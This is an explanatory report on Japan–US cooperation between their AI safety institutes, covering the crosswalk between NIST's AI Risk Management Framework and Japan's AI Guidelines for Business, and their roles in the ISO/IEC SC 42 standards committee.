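# Japan–US coordination on AI safety institutes and AI governance

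## The two institutes and how their cooperation began, 2023–2024

Japan and the United States each founded a government AI safety institute in the winter of 2023–2024. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and technical standards. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened on 14 February 2024. At the time, both governments relied mainly on voluntary guidance for companies that build or use AI, and their officials' first joint task was to compare the two sets of guidance. Since then, Japan has passed an AI promotion law that carries no penalties. The US government renamed its institute and changed its mission in June 2025, and in 2026 it began to control who may use and test the strongest American models. Whether the two governments have grown closer in how they oversee such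 models, or only in how they talk about them, depends largely on what counts as cooperation.

### Frontier models, institutes and voluntary rules

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. In 2024 almost all developers of these models were American companies, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). This matters for any arrangement between Tokyo and Washington because the US government has jurisdiction over the developers, while Japan mostly deals with them as foreign suppliers.

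An AI safety institute is a publicly funded body that gives a government its own technical staff for judging such models. CSIS describes the work of these institutes as research, testing and guidance. Testing, usually called evaluation, means running a model through prepared tasks to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold, for example whether it will help a user plan a cyberattack. In one kind of evaluation, red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. Institutes use what the testers learn to advise developers. They also contribute to technical standards, the agreed definitions and methods that allow two laboratories to test the same model and compare their results.

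NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, issued in April 2024, are voluntary guidance on good practice. The European Union instead passed a statute, the AI Act, which creates duties that regulators and courts can enforce. The EU's AI Office both enforces the act and does the work of a safety institute. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison by the European think tank CFG, places the United States and the United Kingdom at the voluntary end of the range and the EU at the binding end. Japan was also at the voluntary end in 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the Japanese, British and American institutes together as technical government bodies without regulatory powers.

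CSIS likens such institutes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose crash tests and star ratings gave carmakers a commercial reason to build safer cars. The comparison is a little generous, because the highway agency also writes binding standards and can order recalls, and neither AI institute had such powers.

### The US AI Safety Institute

The US government announced its institute in the first week of November 2023, days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), gave it the lead in federal work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The department also asked it to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, provide test environments for outside researchers, and work with similar bodies in allied countries.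 The announcement named only the British institute among these bodies.

The institute's legal basis was weak, because the next president could revoke the executive order behind it and Congress had passed no law establishing it. Companies whose models the institute was to test were among those who wanted such a law. According to CSIS, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter in October 2024 asking Congress to authorise the institute before the end of the year, and leading AI companies had made a similar request in July.

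The American institute was also short of money. Congress cut NIST's research funding from $890 million to $857 million in fiscal year 2024, and NIST planned to use up to $10 million of the reduced sum to launch the institute, as Szakal (2024) told the agency's advisers in *NIST Budget Update*. For 2025 the administration requested a further $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing at NIST, including the institute, but Congress would have to approve it. CFG, which put the British institute's initial funding at over £100 million, judged the American position comparatively weak because it depended on Congress from year to year.

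The institute nevertheless attracted people who knew the technology. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, became head of AI safety. The institute established a presence in the San Francisco Bay Area, partly to recruit. NIST also assembled a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups around the institute. The consortium had more than 200 members at its launch in February 2024 and about 280 when the U.S. Department of Commerce reviewed the executive order's first year. One working group covered dangerous capabilities, including chemical, biological and nuclear risks, cyberattack and a model's ability to replicate itself.

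On 29 August 2024 the US institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it would receive access to major new models from each company before and after public release, and would study with the companies how to measure and reduce risks. It would also suggest safety improvements, working closely with the UK institute. The Japanese institute was not part of this arrangement. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so either company could have withdrawn, and the US institute could not stop a release whatever its tests found. Still, pre-release testing is the closest look at a model that an outside body normally gets, and Kelly told CSIS that all the leading frontier developers had promised to cooperate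 on tests.

### The Japan AI Safety Institute

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's government created J-AISI by administrative decision and placed it inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency that receives its operating grant from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). METI's launch notice, *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), lists three provisional tasks for the institute, which were to examine standards for AI safety evaluation, examine how to carry out such evaluations, and work with foreign counterparts, the American and British institutes in particular. Cooperation with Washington was therefore part of its role from the start, though its tasks did not explicitly include testing frontier models.

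Ten ministries and agencies and five public research and technology bodies support the institute, including the Ministry of Defense, the National Police Agency and the research institute RIKEN. The Cabinet Office's founding plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024) ("Future activities of the AI Safety Institute"), describes how they work together. A liaison council of the ministries, run by the Cabinet Office, meets two or three times a year and sets policy. A steering committee under the institute's director meets monthly. Five small teams at IPA, for planning, technology, frameworks, standards and security, do the daily work. The plan also requires J-AISI to consult the ministries before it takes a position with a foreign body, and to report back promptly afterwards. This rule applies to dealings with the United States, so J-AISI's director had less freedom than Kelly to make an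 agreement alone.

The director, Akiko Murakami, is a former IBM researcher in natural language processing who held the post alongside an executive job at the insurer Sompo Japan. Murakami explained this dual role at the first meeting of the liaison council on 29 February 2024. At the same meeting, the minister in charge, Sanae Takaichi, asked the ministries to lend staff, according to the minutes (Cabinet Office of Japan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨*, 2024).

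By January 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) had about 30 full-time and part-time staff, many on secondment from companies and ministries. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) openly acknowledges that limits on civil service pay and conditions made recruitment hard. The institute also said that Japan's multi-layered governance structure was difficult to make agile, and described itself as a "virtual organization" whose members worked under different rules for handling information. These differences matter because a developer that hands over an unreleased model will want to know exactly who can see it.

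J-AISI's budget is harder to determine. CFG listed its funding as "unclear". METI's January 2025 project plan, *AI安全性確保に関する調査・分析・普及展開事業* ("Surveys, analysis and outreach for AI safety"), describes one source, in which the Cabinet Office transfers money to METI and METI passes it to IPA as an operating grant, but the plan does not give the amount.

The two institutes were similar in size but did different work. According to January 2025 slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), its American counterpart also had roughly 30 staff and aimed to have about 80. The same slides state that "J-AISI is not an R&D organization" and describe it as a hub that surveys the field, supports the ministries and connects companies with researchers. J-AISI is not a regulator either, as its secretary general, Kenji Hiramoto (平本), noted at the start of *AIと規制について* (2024) ("On AI and regulation"), a talk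 about foreign AI laws.

The two institutes also defined "AI safety" differently. CSIS describes the US institute as concerned exclusively with advanced systems. J-AISI's definition includes fairness, privacy, security and transparency in AI systems generally, and its scope ranges from social impact to data quality. A Japanese hospital that buys a diagnostic tool falls within that scope, whether or not the tool is close to the frontier.

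J-AISI's work in its first year fits its mandate. It translated the US AI Risk Management Framework into Japanese and checked the wording with the US Commerce and State Departments. In September 2024 it published guides to what an AI safety evaluation should cover and how to conduct red teaming. Japanese universities and research bodies also evaluated language models at a red-teaming event in Singapore that November. J-AISI's report on 2024 lists no agreement with a developer for access to unreleased models. The report says that the American and British institutes evaluated models alongside industry, and it lists working groups for sectors such as healthcare and disaster prevention among J-AISI's plans for 2025.

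J-AISI's different role suited Japan, which had few frontier developers to test and many businesses that needed to know how to use other people's models safely. But it meant that when the two institutes met, the US institute could discuss models it expected to examine before release, while J-AISI could talk mainly about methods.

### From Hiroshima to Seoul

The diplomacy began before either institute existed. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, and at the Hiroshima summit in May, Kishida proposed what became the Hiroshima AI Process. By October, this joint effort had produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In early November, the British government held its AI Safety Summit, where the United States and the United Kingdom announced their institutes. Kishida took part online from Tokyo on 2 November (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

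Japan followed seven weeks later. On 21 December 2023, Kishida told the government's AI Strategy Council that Britain and the United States had created bodies for AI safety research and that Japan needed one to work with them, study evaluation methods and draw up standards. The minutes, the Japanese Cabinet Office's *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) ("Seventh AI Strategy Council, summary of proceedings"), give a target of about January, but the institute was launched in mid-February. American and Japanese officials had already started work in January on a crosswalk between the AI RMF and the Japanese business guidelines, a document that sets the terms of the two frameworks side by side.

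Biden and Kishida met in Washington on 10 April 2024. Their summit statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *United States-Japan Joint Leaders' Statement*, covers subjects as varied as missiles, lunar rovers and offshore wind, and mentions the institutes in only one sentence. In that sentence, which also covers the Hiroshima AI Process, the leaders said they were committed to "strengthening collaboration between the national AI Safety Institutes".

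The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024), which the two governments coordinated, gives a longer version. In it, they planned to help each other set up the institutes and pledged "future collaboration, including on interoperable standards, methods, and evaluations for AI safety". Interoperable here means that each country keeps its own rules, but a test or document made for one is useful in the other. The fact sheet also mentions the crosswalk as work in progress.

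Neither text commits anyone to a particular test, date or budget. Neither gives Japan access to unreleased American models or the results of American evaluations, and neither affects domestic law. The fact sheet's introduction describes its contents as "political understandings" and plans for further activity, meaning that its promises are not legally enforceable.

The leaders' joint statement gave cooperation between the Japanese and US AI institutes only a clause. The same statement welcomed a signed memorandum of cooperation on quantum computing between NIST, the US institute's parent, and a Japanese national laboratory. That month, the United States also signed a memorandum with the United Kingdom for close collaboration between their AI institutes. The British institute had grown out of an existing task force on frontier AI and had more to offer a partner, which probably explains much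 of the difference. Such brief mentions are also common in leaders' statements, and J-AISI was only eight weeks old, which may also have contributed.

Cooperation became multilateral at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Japan, the United States and other governments adopted the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. The statement refers to "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes but, as CSIS observed, sets no specific goals or mechanisms. Cooperation "may include" coordinating research, sharing information, and exchanging or jointly developing evaluations. Kishida said in a video message that J-AISI would work with international partners towards interoperable methods of safety evaluation (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *ＡＩソウル・サミット 首脳セッション 岸田総理発言（ビデオメッセージ）*, 2024). On the same day, 21 May, Raimondo announced that the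 United States would help launch a global network of institutes and bring them together near San Francisco later in the year. The announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, listed Japan among the countries with which the US institute already collaborated. The resulting International Network first met in November 2024, with ten members.

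The two institutes were in frequent but light contact that spring. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Overview of the AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024) lists a panel with the American and British directors at Stanford on 16 April, a round table and exchange of views in Seoul on 21–22 May, and an online panel with the US director on 31 May. The crosswalk was the written product of the relationship's first year.

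### Four measures of convergence

Statements like those of April and May 2024 can make two governments look closer than they are, so it helps to distinguish four possible meanings of "convergence."

Shared vocabulary is the easiest to achieve because it requires no policy changes or testing. Two governments have it when the terms in their guidance correspond, so a company following one framework can work out where it stands under the other.

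Shared tests require more of both institutes than shared definitions, because two bodies can agree on what "robustness" means and still measure it in incompatible ways. The institutes would run the same evaluation on a model under the same conditions, so that they could compare or accept each other's results.

An institute will learn more from testing a model before release, perhaps with some safeguards removed, than from testing only the version available to any paying customer. The August 2024 memoranda gave the US institute a way to get early access. For Japan to share in that access, the developers would have to offer J-AISI similar terms, or the US government would have to pass on what it learned.

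A developer has shared legal duties when both governments require comparable things of it, such as reporting a serious incident or assessing a model before release, and it faces consequences in both countries for failing to comply. The wording need not be identical. Two voluntary codes do not qualify, even if they are very similar, because a developer can leave either one without breaking the law.

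## The crosswalk between NIST's risk framework and Japan's business guidelines

American and Japanese officials published their crosswalk in two parts, in April and September 2024. The first part compares definitions and the second compares advice, topic by topic. The two parts total 21 pages and consist almost entirely of tables. Their purpose is to establish a shared vocabulary, which is the easiest kind of convergence.

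### Two frameworks with different plans

In a 2020 act, Congress directed NIST to write a framework for managing AI risk, and NIST released it in January 2023 after three workshops and two public drafts. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Governing means setting up the policies, responsibilities and habits that the other three depend on, and it applies at every stage. Mapping means establishing what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. Measuring means testing for those harms and tracking them. Managing means deciding which risks to treat first and committing staff and money to them. A bank that wants a customer chatbot would put someone in charge of it (govern), list the ways it could mislead people (map), count how often it does so in trials (measure), and then fix, restrict or abandon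 it (manage).

Each function has numbered subcategories, more than 70 in all, and a companion Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory. NIST also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

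Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications merged three older sets of guidance into the AI Guidelines for Business. The ministries' *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026) summarises the current text in English. The guidelines have ten common guiding principles. Each business should act on seven itself: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. It should pursue the other three, which are education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation, together with the rest of society.

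The guidelines then sort businesses into three kinds. An AI developer builds AI systems. An AI provider incorporates them into a product or service and supplies it to others. An AI business user uses that product or service in its own work. The guidelines don't cover people who use AI privately or companies that only supply data. Each kind of business has its own coded list of actions. Item P-6 i, for example, is the first thing a provider should do under the sixth principle, transparency. The main text covers what to do and why, and a much longer appendix covers how to do it.

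The AI RMF is organized by stage of work, while the Japanese guidelines are organized by type of business. One AI RMF subcategory can correspond to a dozen passages across several chapters of the Japanese guidelines, so finding them by hand would be slow.

Separately from the crosswalk, the two ministries list AI RMF 1.0 among the documents they drew on for the ten principles, along with texts from the OECD, UNESCO and the EU. Where the American and Japanese advice agrees, it may be because Japanese officials had read the American advice first. The agreement is useful for companies, but it is weaker evidence of convergence than if the two governments had reached the same view independently.

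### Definitions and topics

In NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, the US framework and the Japanese guidelines are closest on security and robustness. Both define security in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and robustness as maintaining performance when conditions vary. The Japanese definition of robustness adds that a system should avoid badly wrong decisions about unrelated events.

Both documents cover accuracy, but they define it somewhat differently. NIST uses the definition from an international standard, which is the closeness of a result to the true value. The Japanese guidelines call a system accurate if it "works satisfactorily for the requirements". A model that reads 92 out of 100 forms correctly is therefore accurate in the Japanese sense if the customer required 90, but not if the customer required 95. NIST's definition does not depend on the customer's requirements.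 The definitions of reliability also differ, because NIST's requires an item to perform without failure for a given time and the Japanese one does not mention time.

NIST describes safety as a property of the system, which should not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. The Japanese guidelines describe it as a responsibility of the business, which should not harm the lives, bodies and property of the people involved. This difference recurs throughout the table. On fairness, NIST distinguishes bias from institutions and society, from data and algorithms, and from human thinking. The Japanese guidelines have no such categories. Under them, businesses should work against discrimination and judge whether any bias they cannot remove is acceptable in light of human rights and cultural diversity.

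Some terms are defined in only one of the two documents. The Japanese guidelines do not define validation, resilience, explainability, interpretability or privacy, although privacy protection is one of their ten principles. The AI RMF does not define human-centricity, education and literacy, fair competition or innovation. The last two are economic aims, which would be unusual in a risk framework.

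For the second part, officials compared concepts instead of definitions. NIST's *Crosswalk 2* lists 39 topics from the Playbook, along with the AI RMF subcategories that deal with each topic and the passages that Japan identified as corresponding to them. A final column records how the two compare, and for 33 topics the entry is "No differences noted." A footnote explains that the officials found no major conceptual difference, which does not mean that none exists.

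| Fit | Definitions (April 2024) | Topics (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Security, robustness | 33 topics, including incidents, documentation and human oversight |
| Partial | Safety, accuracy, reliability, transparency, fairness | Adversarial attacks, deployment, decommissioning, diversity, drift, pre-trained models |
| American text only | Validation, resilience, explainability, interpretability, privacy | None |
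| Japanese text only | Accountability, human-centricity, education and literacy, fair competition, innovation | None, because all the topics come from NIST's Playbook |

Officials did not grade the definitions, so the grades in the middle column come from comparing the wording. Because the officials took every topic in the September table from an American document, the table can show where Japan falls short of the AI RMF or goes further on an American topic, but it has no row for a Japanese concern that NIST does not share.

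The two tables can both be true, although they can appear to contradict each other. In April the Japanese side had no definition of explainability, interpretability, resilience or privacy, yet in September the officials noted no differences on any of them. The guidelines require a business to obey privacy law and publish a privacy policy, for example, without defining privacy. A company's lawyers therefore can't use a row that notes no differences to determine whether the two governments mean the same thing by "privacy".

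The six partial matches are more informative than the 33 close ones, because there the officials had to write down what differed:

- On adversarial attacks, meaning deliberate attempts to fool or break a system, both texts recognise the danger, but only NIST stresses red teaming as a response.
- On drift, the decline in a model's performance as the world moves away from its training data, both mention the risk and NIST adds regular monitoring.
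- On decommissioning, NIST is concerned with switching a system off safely. The Japanese guidelines are concerned with what a business tells people afterwards.
- On deployment, the Japanese guidelines go further and suggest incentives for reporting problems.
- On diversity, both want a range of people involved in assessing risk, and NIST also wants a range of disciplines.
- On pre-trained models, which a company takes from someone else and adapts, NIST emphasises monitoring and controls on outside suppliers. The Japanese text has more on poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data.

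The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) dealt with the first of these gaps quickly, publishing its guide to red teaming in the same month the second table came out. It says it built on the crosswalk in developing both that guide and its guide to safety evaluation. This is probably the clearest practical effect the crosswalk has had on Japanese policy.

Language was a separate difficulty, because the crosswalk is in English and the ministries label their English outline of the guidelines a provisional translation. J-AISI aimed to settle a single interpretation of the terms with the US government through its July 2024 translations of the AI RMF and the Playbook. Without a shared interpretation, two Japanese companies could have translated "resilience" differently while each believed it was following NIST.

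### One company's documents in two countries

Suppose a company in Osaka trains a model to flag suspicious insurance claims and sells it as an online service to insurers in Japan and the United States. Under Japan's guidelines, the company is both a developer and a provider, and the insurers are business users. The company has written its documents to suit those guidelines, and a customer in Ohio asks whether the documents also satisfy the AI RMF.

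Under item D-7 ii, the company has described how it developed the model, how it collected and labelled the data, and which algorithms it used. Under P-6 i, it has described the architecture of the service and how it processes data. Under P-7 ii, it has drawn up service agreements and privacy policies. Under the accountability principle, it should keep these records available for a set period, in a form that suits their use.

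The company can use the documentation row of the September table to match these items to seven American subcategories. Among these, Govern 1.6 calls for an inventory of the organisation's AI systems. Map 2.2 calls for a record of the system's knowledge limits and of how people will use and oversee its output. Map 3.3 calls for a statement of the system's intended scope, and Measure 2.1 for a record of the test sets, metrics and tools used in testing.

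The company already has some of this material. Its development file records the model's purpose, and under item D-7 i the company has written down that output quality may change after release. It may well have no inventory, and none of the three Japanese documentation items specifically mentions test sets or metrics. The company will have to write those parts for its American customer, even though the comparison for this row is "No differences noted."

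The same row would slightly mislead an American company going the other way. It omits D-6 i, under which the two ministries also ask developers to preserve work records so that someone can verify the system later. Most people would call that documentation, but the item appears under transparency and drift, where a hurried reader might not look.

Testing is harder to match between the two documents. NIST groups it under the heading TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and the table lists 21 American subcategories for it, mostly from the measure function. The nine Japanese references include the transparency principle, items on bias in data and algorithms, an item on informing stakeholders, and a principle from the Hiroshima AI Process on identifying, evaluating and mitigating risks. Several of these concern what a test might examine, not testing itself. The officials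 again noted no differences.

The Osaka company would learn from this row that both governments want it to test its model, but not how many claims to test it on, which groups of claimants to compare or what rate of false accusations is too high. Neither framework specifies these details, so the officials could not map them.

### What the crosswalk leaves undone

The crosswalk mainly saves companies from having to read two long frameworks in parallel to find the passages on topics such as incidents or human oversight. It also gives them a short list of topics where they should expect extra work, and helps them describe their practices to foreign customers in terms those customers know.

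The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) went further, writing that the crosswalk had confirmed interoperability between the two countries on AI risk management. It also argued that Japanese companies can use the AI RMF as a bridge to other countries' guidelines and to international standards, because NIST has compared the AI RMF with them. Companies can use it this way, but each mapping loses some precision. The Japanese and American definitions of accuracy already differ, and mapping the American definition to a third country's could widen the gap without anyone noticing.

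Some of the crosswalk's references are also less reliable than they look. For "Secure and Resilient", the only main-text passage Japan supplied is the eighth principle, on education and literacy, although the security principle is the fifth. This may be a slip, and the same row cites the right appendix items on security mechanisms, but a company should check the source before relying on any entry.

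The crosswalk also does not create mutual recognition, in which one country accepts the other's tests or certificates. Neither government certifies companies against its framework, so there are no certificates to accept. A company that wants one could turn to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems that independent auditors can check companies against. The crosswalk also does not provide a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a business from liability if it follows a specified practice. The officials were comparing two sets of voluntary advice and had no power to grant such protection. If the Osaka company's model wrongly accuses a policyholder of fraud, a court in Ohio will apply that state's law. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has not made the guidelines binding in Japan.

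Singapore's crosswalk with NIST, published in October 2023, is a little closer to practice. *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, a guide from the privacy think tank FPF, describes how it works. AI Verify is a voluntary kit that companies use to run software tests on their models and record whether they have carried out certain processes. Officials matched the process checks to the AI RMF's categories. A check can match two categories, as one on accountability does with Govern 4 and Govern 5. Officials did not map the software tests, because the AI RMF has no testing kit of its own.

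The test results can still be useful to an American customer. For Measure 2.11, the fairness measure, the Playbook suggests comparing error rates between groups of people, and AI Verify's fairness test produces such figures. A company in Singapore can therefore present a completed check as evidence towards an AI RMF outcome, while the company in Osaka can only cite a passage it says it has followed. But AI Verify was built for conventional models that classify things or predict numbers, and in 2023 it did not cover generative AI.

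Neither crosswalk helps much with frontier models. None of the 39 topics in the US–Japan table is about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape human control. The nearest is "Risky Emergent Behavior", meaning unplanned harmful abilities or conduct. NIST lists five subcategories for it, but the only Japanese reference is the general security principle, which is about protecting systems from outside attack rather than unplanned behavior.

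This is partly a fault of the mapping, since relevant material existed on both sides. The Japanese guidelines include the Hiroshima code of conduct, whose first item lists weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and self-replication among the risks developers should consider. The September table cites that item in six rows, including those on privacy and fairness, but not in the rows on safety, testing or emergent behaviour. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a Generative AI Profile from July 2024, which covers help with chemical and biological weapons among other risks. The profile came out two months before the September table, but the officials compared only the original framework.

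### Revisions since 2024

Japan has continued to revise its guidelines, releasing version 1.01 in November 2024, version 1.1 in spring 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. The Japan AI Safety Institute helped make the crosswalk, and its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes it as joint secretariat, with METI, of the study group that keeps the guidelines up to date.

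The references in the 2024 table still work after the revisions. Version 1.2 keeps the ten principles, the three kinds of business and the coded items. D-7 ii and P-6 i still lead to passages on documentation, and even the references to the appendix on contracts still lead to sections on accountability and on sharing risk along a supply chain.

However, the two ministries' *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026) also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and physical AI, such as delivery robots. The 2024 table has no topic for either. The ministries' own comparison with foreign frameworks, in the ninth appendix, is available only in Japanese and still refers to the AI RMF of January 2023.

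The American side has changed less in substance, though it may change soon. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF. More than a year later, NIST was still revising the framework and offering version 1.0 for download. No revised text had appeared by early December 2026, so the crosswalk's references to the AI RMF also hold for now.

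If NIST carries out the instruction, the damage to the mapping will be limited. The rows most likely to be affected are those on diversity and environmental impact, and possibly the one on fairness. Japan has not moved in this direction. The two ministries list disinformation, loss of diversity and inclusion, and energy consumption among the risks of AI, and in the first of the ten principles they ask businesses to take measures against disinformation. In April 2024 officials cited those measures as context for two characteristics in the NIST framework, safety and fairness. After a revision, a Japanese company following its government's advice on these subjects could find nothing in the NIST framework to compare it with.

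NIST has also been writing new guidance outside the crosswalk. In August 2026 it released a draft method for designing AI evaluations, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage way for organisations to build tests around their own objectives. This method is much closer to what the Osaka company needed than anything in the TEVV row. The US government also completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month, but according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) it had not released the text. Japanese officials have not seen it either, so they cannot compare it with their guidelines.

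The two countries no longer share even the term "AI". On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. By the next day NIST had updated its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which has the new heading but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. In November NIST (2026) issued a draft glossary of attacks on machine learning that refers throughout to "SI systems".

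The new American term "super intelligence" changes only the label for AI. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the federal medical research agency, applies the definition of AI already in US law, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, likewise found that legal definitions had not changed for now, but expected the new term to cause trouble for companies' governance programmes. The term could mislead Japanese readers in particular, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. A literal translation would make advice about ordinary software read as advice about such a system.

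In its account of its work up to March 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) describes a plan for a "resource cross-walk", a standard procedure for comparing guides, evaluation datasets and similar materials, but mentions no new crosswalk with NIST. J-AISI staff planned a discussion paper on the idea for that month. Comparing datasets would go further than comparing definitions, because it could show whether Japanese and American tests use the same questions.

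## US and Japanese work in international AI standards bodies

Japan and the United States both help write international standards for AI. These standards are harder to change than the two national documents the crosswalk connects, because many countries agree on a single text and have to vote again to revise it. Either government can rewrite its own national document at any time.

### How SC 42 makes a standard

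Most of this work takes place in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee of a joint committee on information technology. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) runs the joint committee with its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its members are national standards bodies, including the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, and the Japanese Industrial Standards Committee (JISC), an advisory council at the economy ministry METI. According to the subcommittee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), it has 49 voting members, 26 observers and more than 800 individual experts.

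A standard begins as a proposal, which the voting members accept or reject. A working group of experts then drafts the text and revises it in response to national comments. When the draft is mature, each national body consults companies, researchers and others in its country and casts a vote. ISO requires two-thirds of the committee's voting members to vote in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes to be against. A final two-month yes-or-no ballot follows.

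No two countries can control this process. Japan and the United States have one vote each, and stopping a draft would take 13 votes against if all 49 voting members and nobody else voted.

Writing international AI standards is slow. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known standard from the ISO/IEC committee on AI, SC 42, took more than four years, according to a history of the committee's meetings (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management standard for AI at a meeting in Tokyo in October 2019. It approved a study justifying the project in April 2020 and a project plan that October, two years before the release of ChatGPT. The standard came out in December 2023.

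### Who holds the posts

ANSI provides the secretariat, which circulates drafts and organises meetings and ballots. The committee manager, Heather Benko, works for ANSI. The chair, Wael William Diab, is also American and has held the post since the committee began. Diab's term runs to the end of 2027, according to ISO.

Convenors lead the working groups, where experts draft the documents. SC 42 shares the work of joint groups with another committee, which may name its own convenor.

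| Group | Subject | Convenors' countries, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundations, including ISO/IEC 42001 | Ireland |
| WG 2 | Data | United States |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | Ireland |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Japan |
| WG 5 | Computational methods | China |
| JWG 2 | Testing of AI systems | United Kingdom |
| JWG 3 | Health informatics | Japan |
| JWG 4 | Functional safety | Italy |
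| JWG 5 | Natural language processing | France, South Africa |
| JWG 6 | Conformity assessment | Switzerland, Australia |
| JWG 7 | Financial systems | Ireland, United States |

The American convenors are David Boyd for data and Jim Northey, who represents ISO's financial services committee in the joint group on finance. Nobuhiro Hosokawa leads the group on applications, and another Japanese expert, Yuchang Cheng, is its secretary. Shusaku Tsumoto is SC 42's convenor for health.

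The United States has the most influence over how the committee is run, though a chair is supposed to be neutral between countries. Neither the United States nor Japan leads the groups on management systems, trustworthiness or testing, whose work is the most relevant to overseeing frontier models.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation controls its use of AI. It applies to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. ISMS-AC's *What is an AIMS?*, a guide from a Japanese accreditation body, explains the main steps. The organisation assesses the risks of its AI systems and their impact on people throughout each system's life. It chooses measures to deal with those risks, then checks them against the standard's reference list to see whether it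 has overlooked any. The list has 38 items, on subjects such as data and the life cycle of systems. The organisation then repeatedly checks its results and improves the management system.

The Osaka company sells a model that flags suspicious insurance claims. An auditor would want to see that the company had considered what happens to policyholders whose claims are wrongly flagged, put someone in charge of that risk and checked whether its measures worked. The standard does not set a maximum rate of wrongly flagged claims, so the company has to choose one and defend it.

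Accreditation bodies use a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, to check the certifiers who audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. The Japanese accreditation body ISMS-AC began accepting applications from certifiers the day after ISO/IEC 42006 was published in July 2025. In January 2026 it accredited the first two certifiers in Japan, SGS Japan and TÜV Rheinland Japan, according to JIPDEC's *ISMS-ACが国内の認証機関に対して初の AIMS認定！* (2026) ("ISMS-AC grants its first AIMS accreditations to certifiers in Japan").

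The American market was larger by then. *AIMS適合性評価制度の概要* ("Overview of the AIMS conformity assessment scheme", 2026), by Tetsuya Gunji (郡司), lists three American accreditation bodies, which had accredited 11, nine and three certifiers. Some certifiers may be counted more than once, since they can hold several accreditations. Gunji's examples of certified organisations include Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft in the United States, and NTT Data and the camera maker i-PRO in Japan.

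The Japanese government has been more involved than the US government in bringing the standard into national use. Japan adopted a translation as a national standard, JIS Q 42001, on 20 August 2025, with the METI minister as the responsible authority. The Japanese version of the standard for certifiers, JSA's *JIS Q 42006* (2026), followed exactly a year later. In the United States, certification has grown mainly as a private market, and the government's guidance remains the AI RMF.

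Certificates could eventually provide the mutual recognition that the crosswalk lacks. Accreditation bodies in the Asia-Pacific region have an arrangement to treat certificates issued under one another's supervision as equivalent, and in July 2024 they agreed to extend it to ISO/IEC 42001. ISMS-AC joined the arrangement for information security in 2018 but was still preparing to sign for AI in June 2026, according to its slides (ISMS-AC, 2026). Once it signs, the Osaka company's certificate should carry the same weight as one issued under another signatory. The two governments would not be parties to the arrangement.

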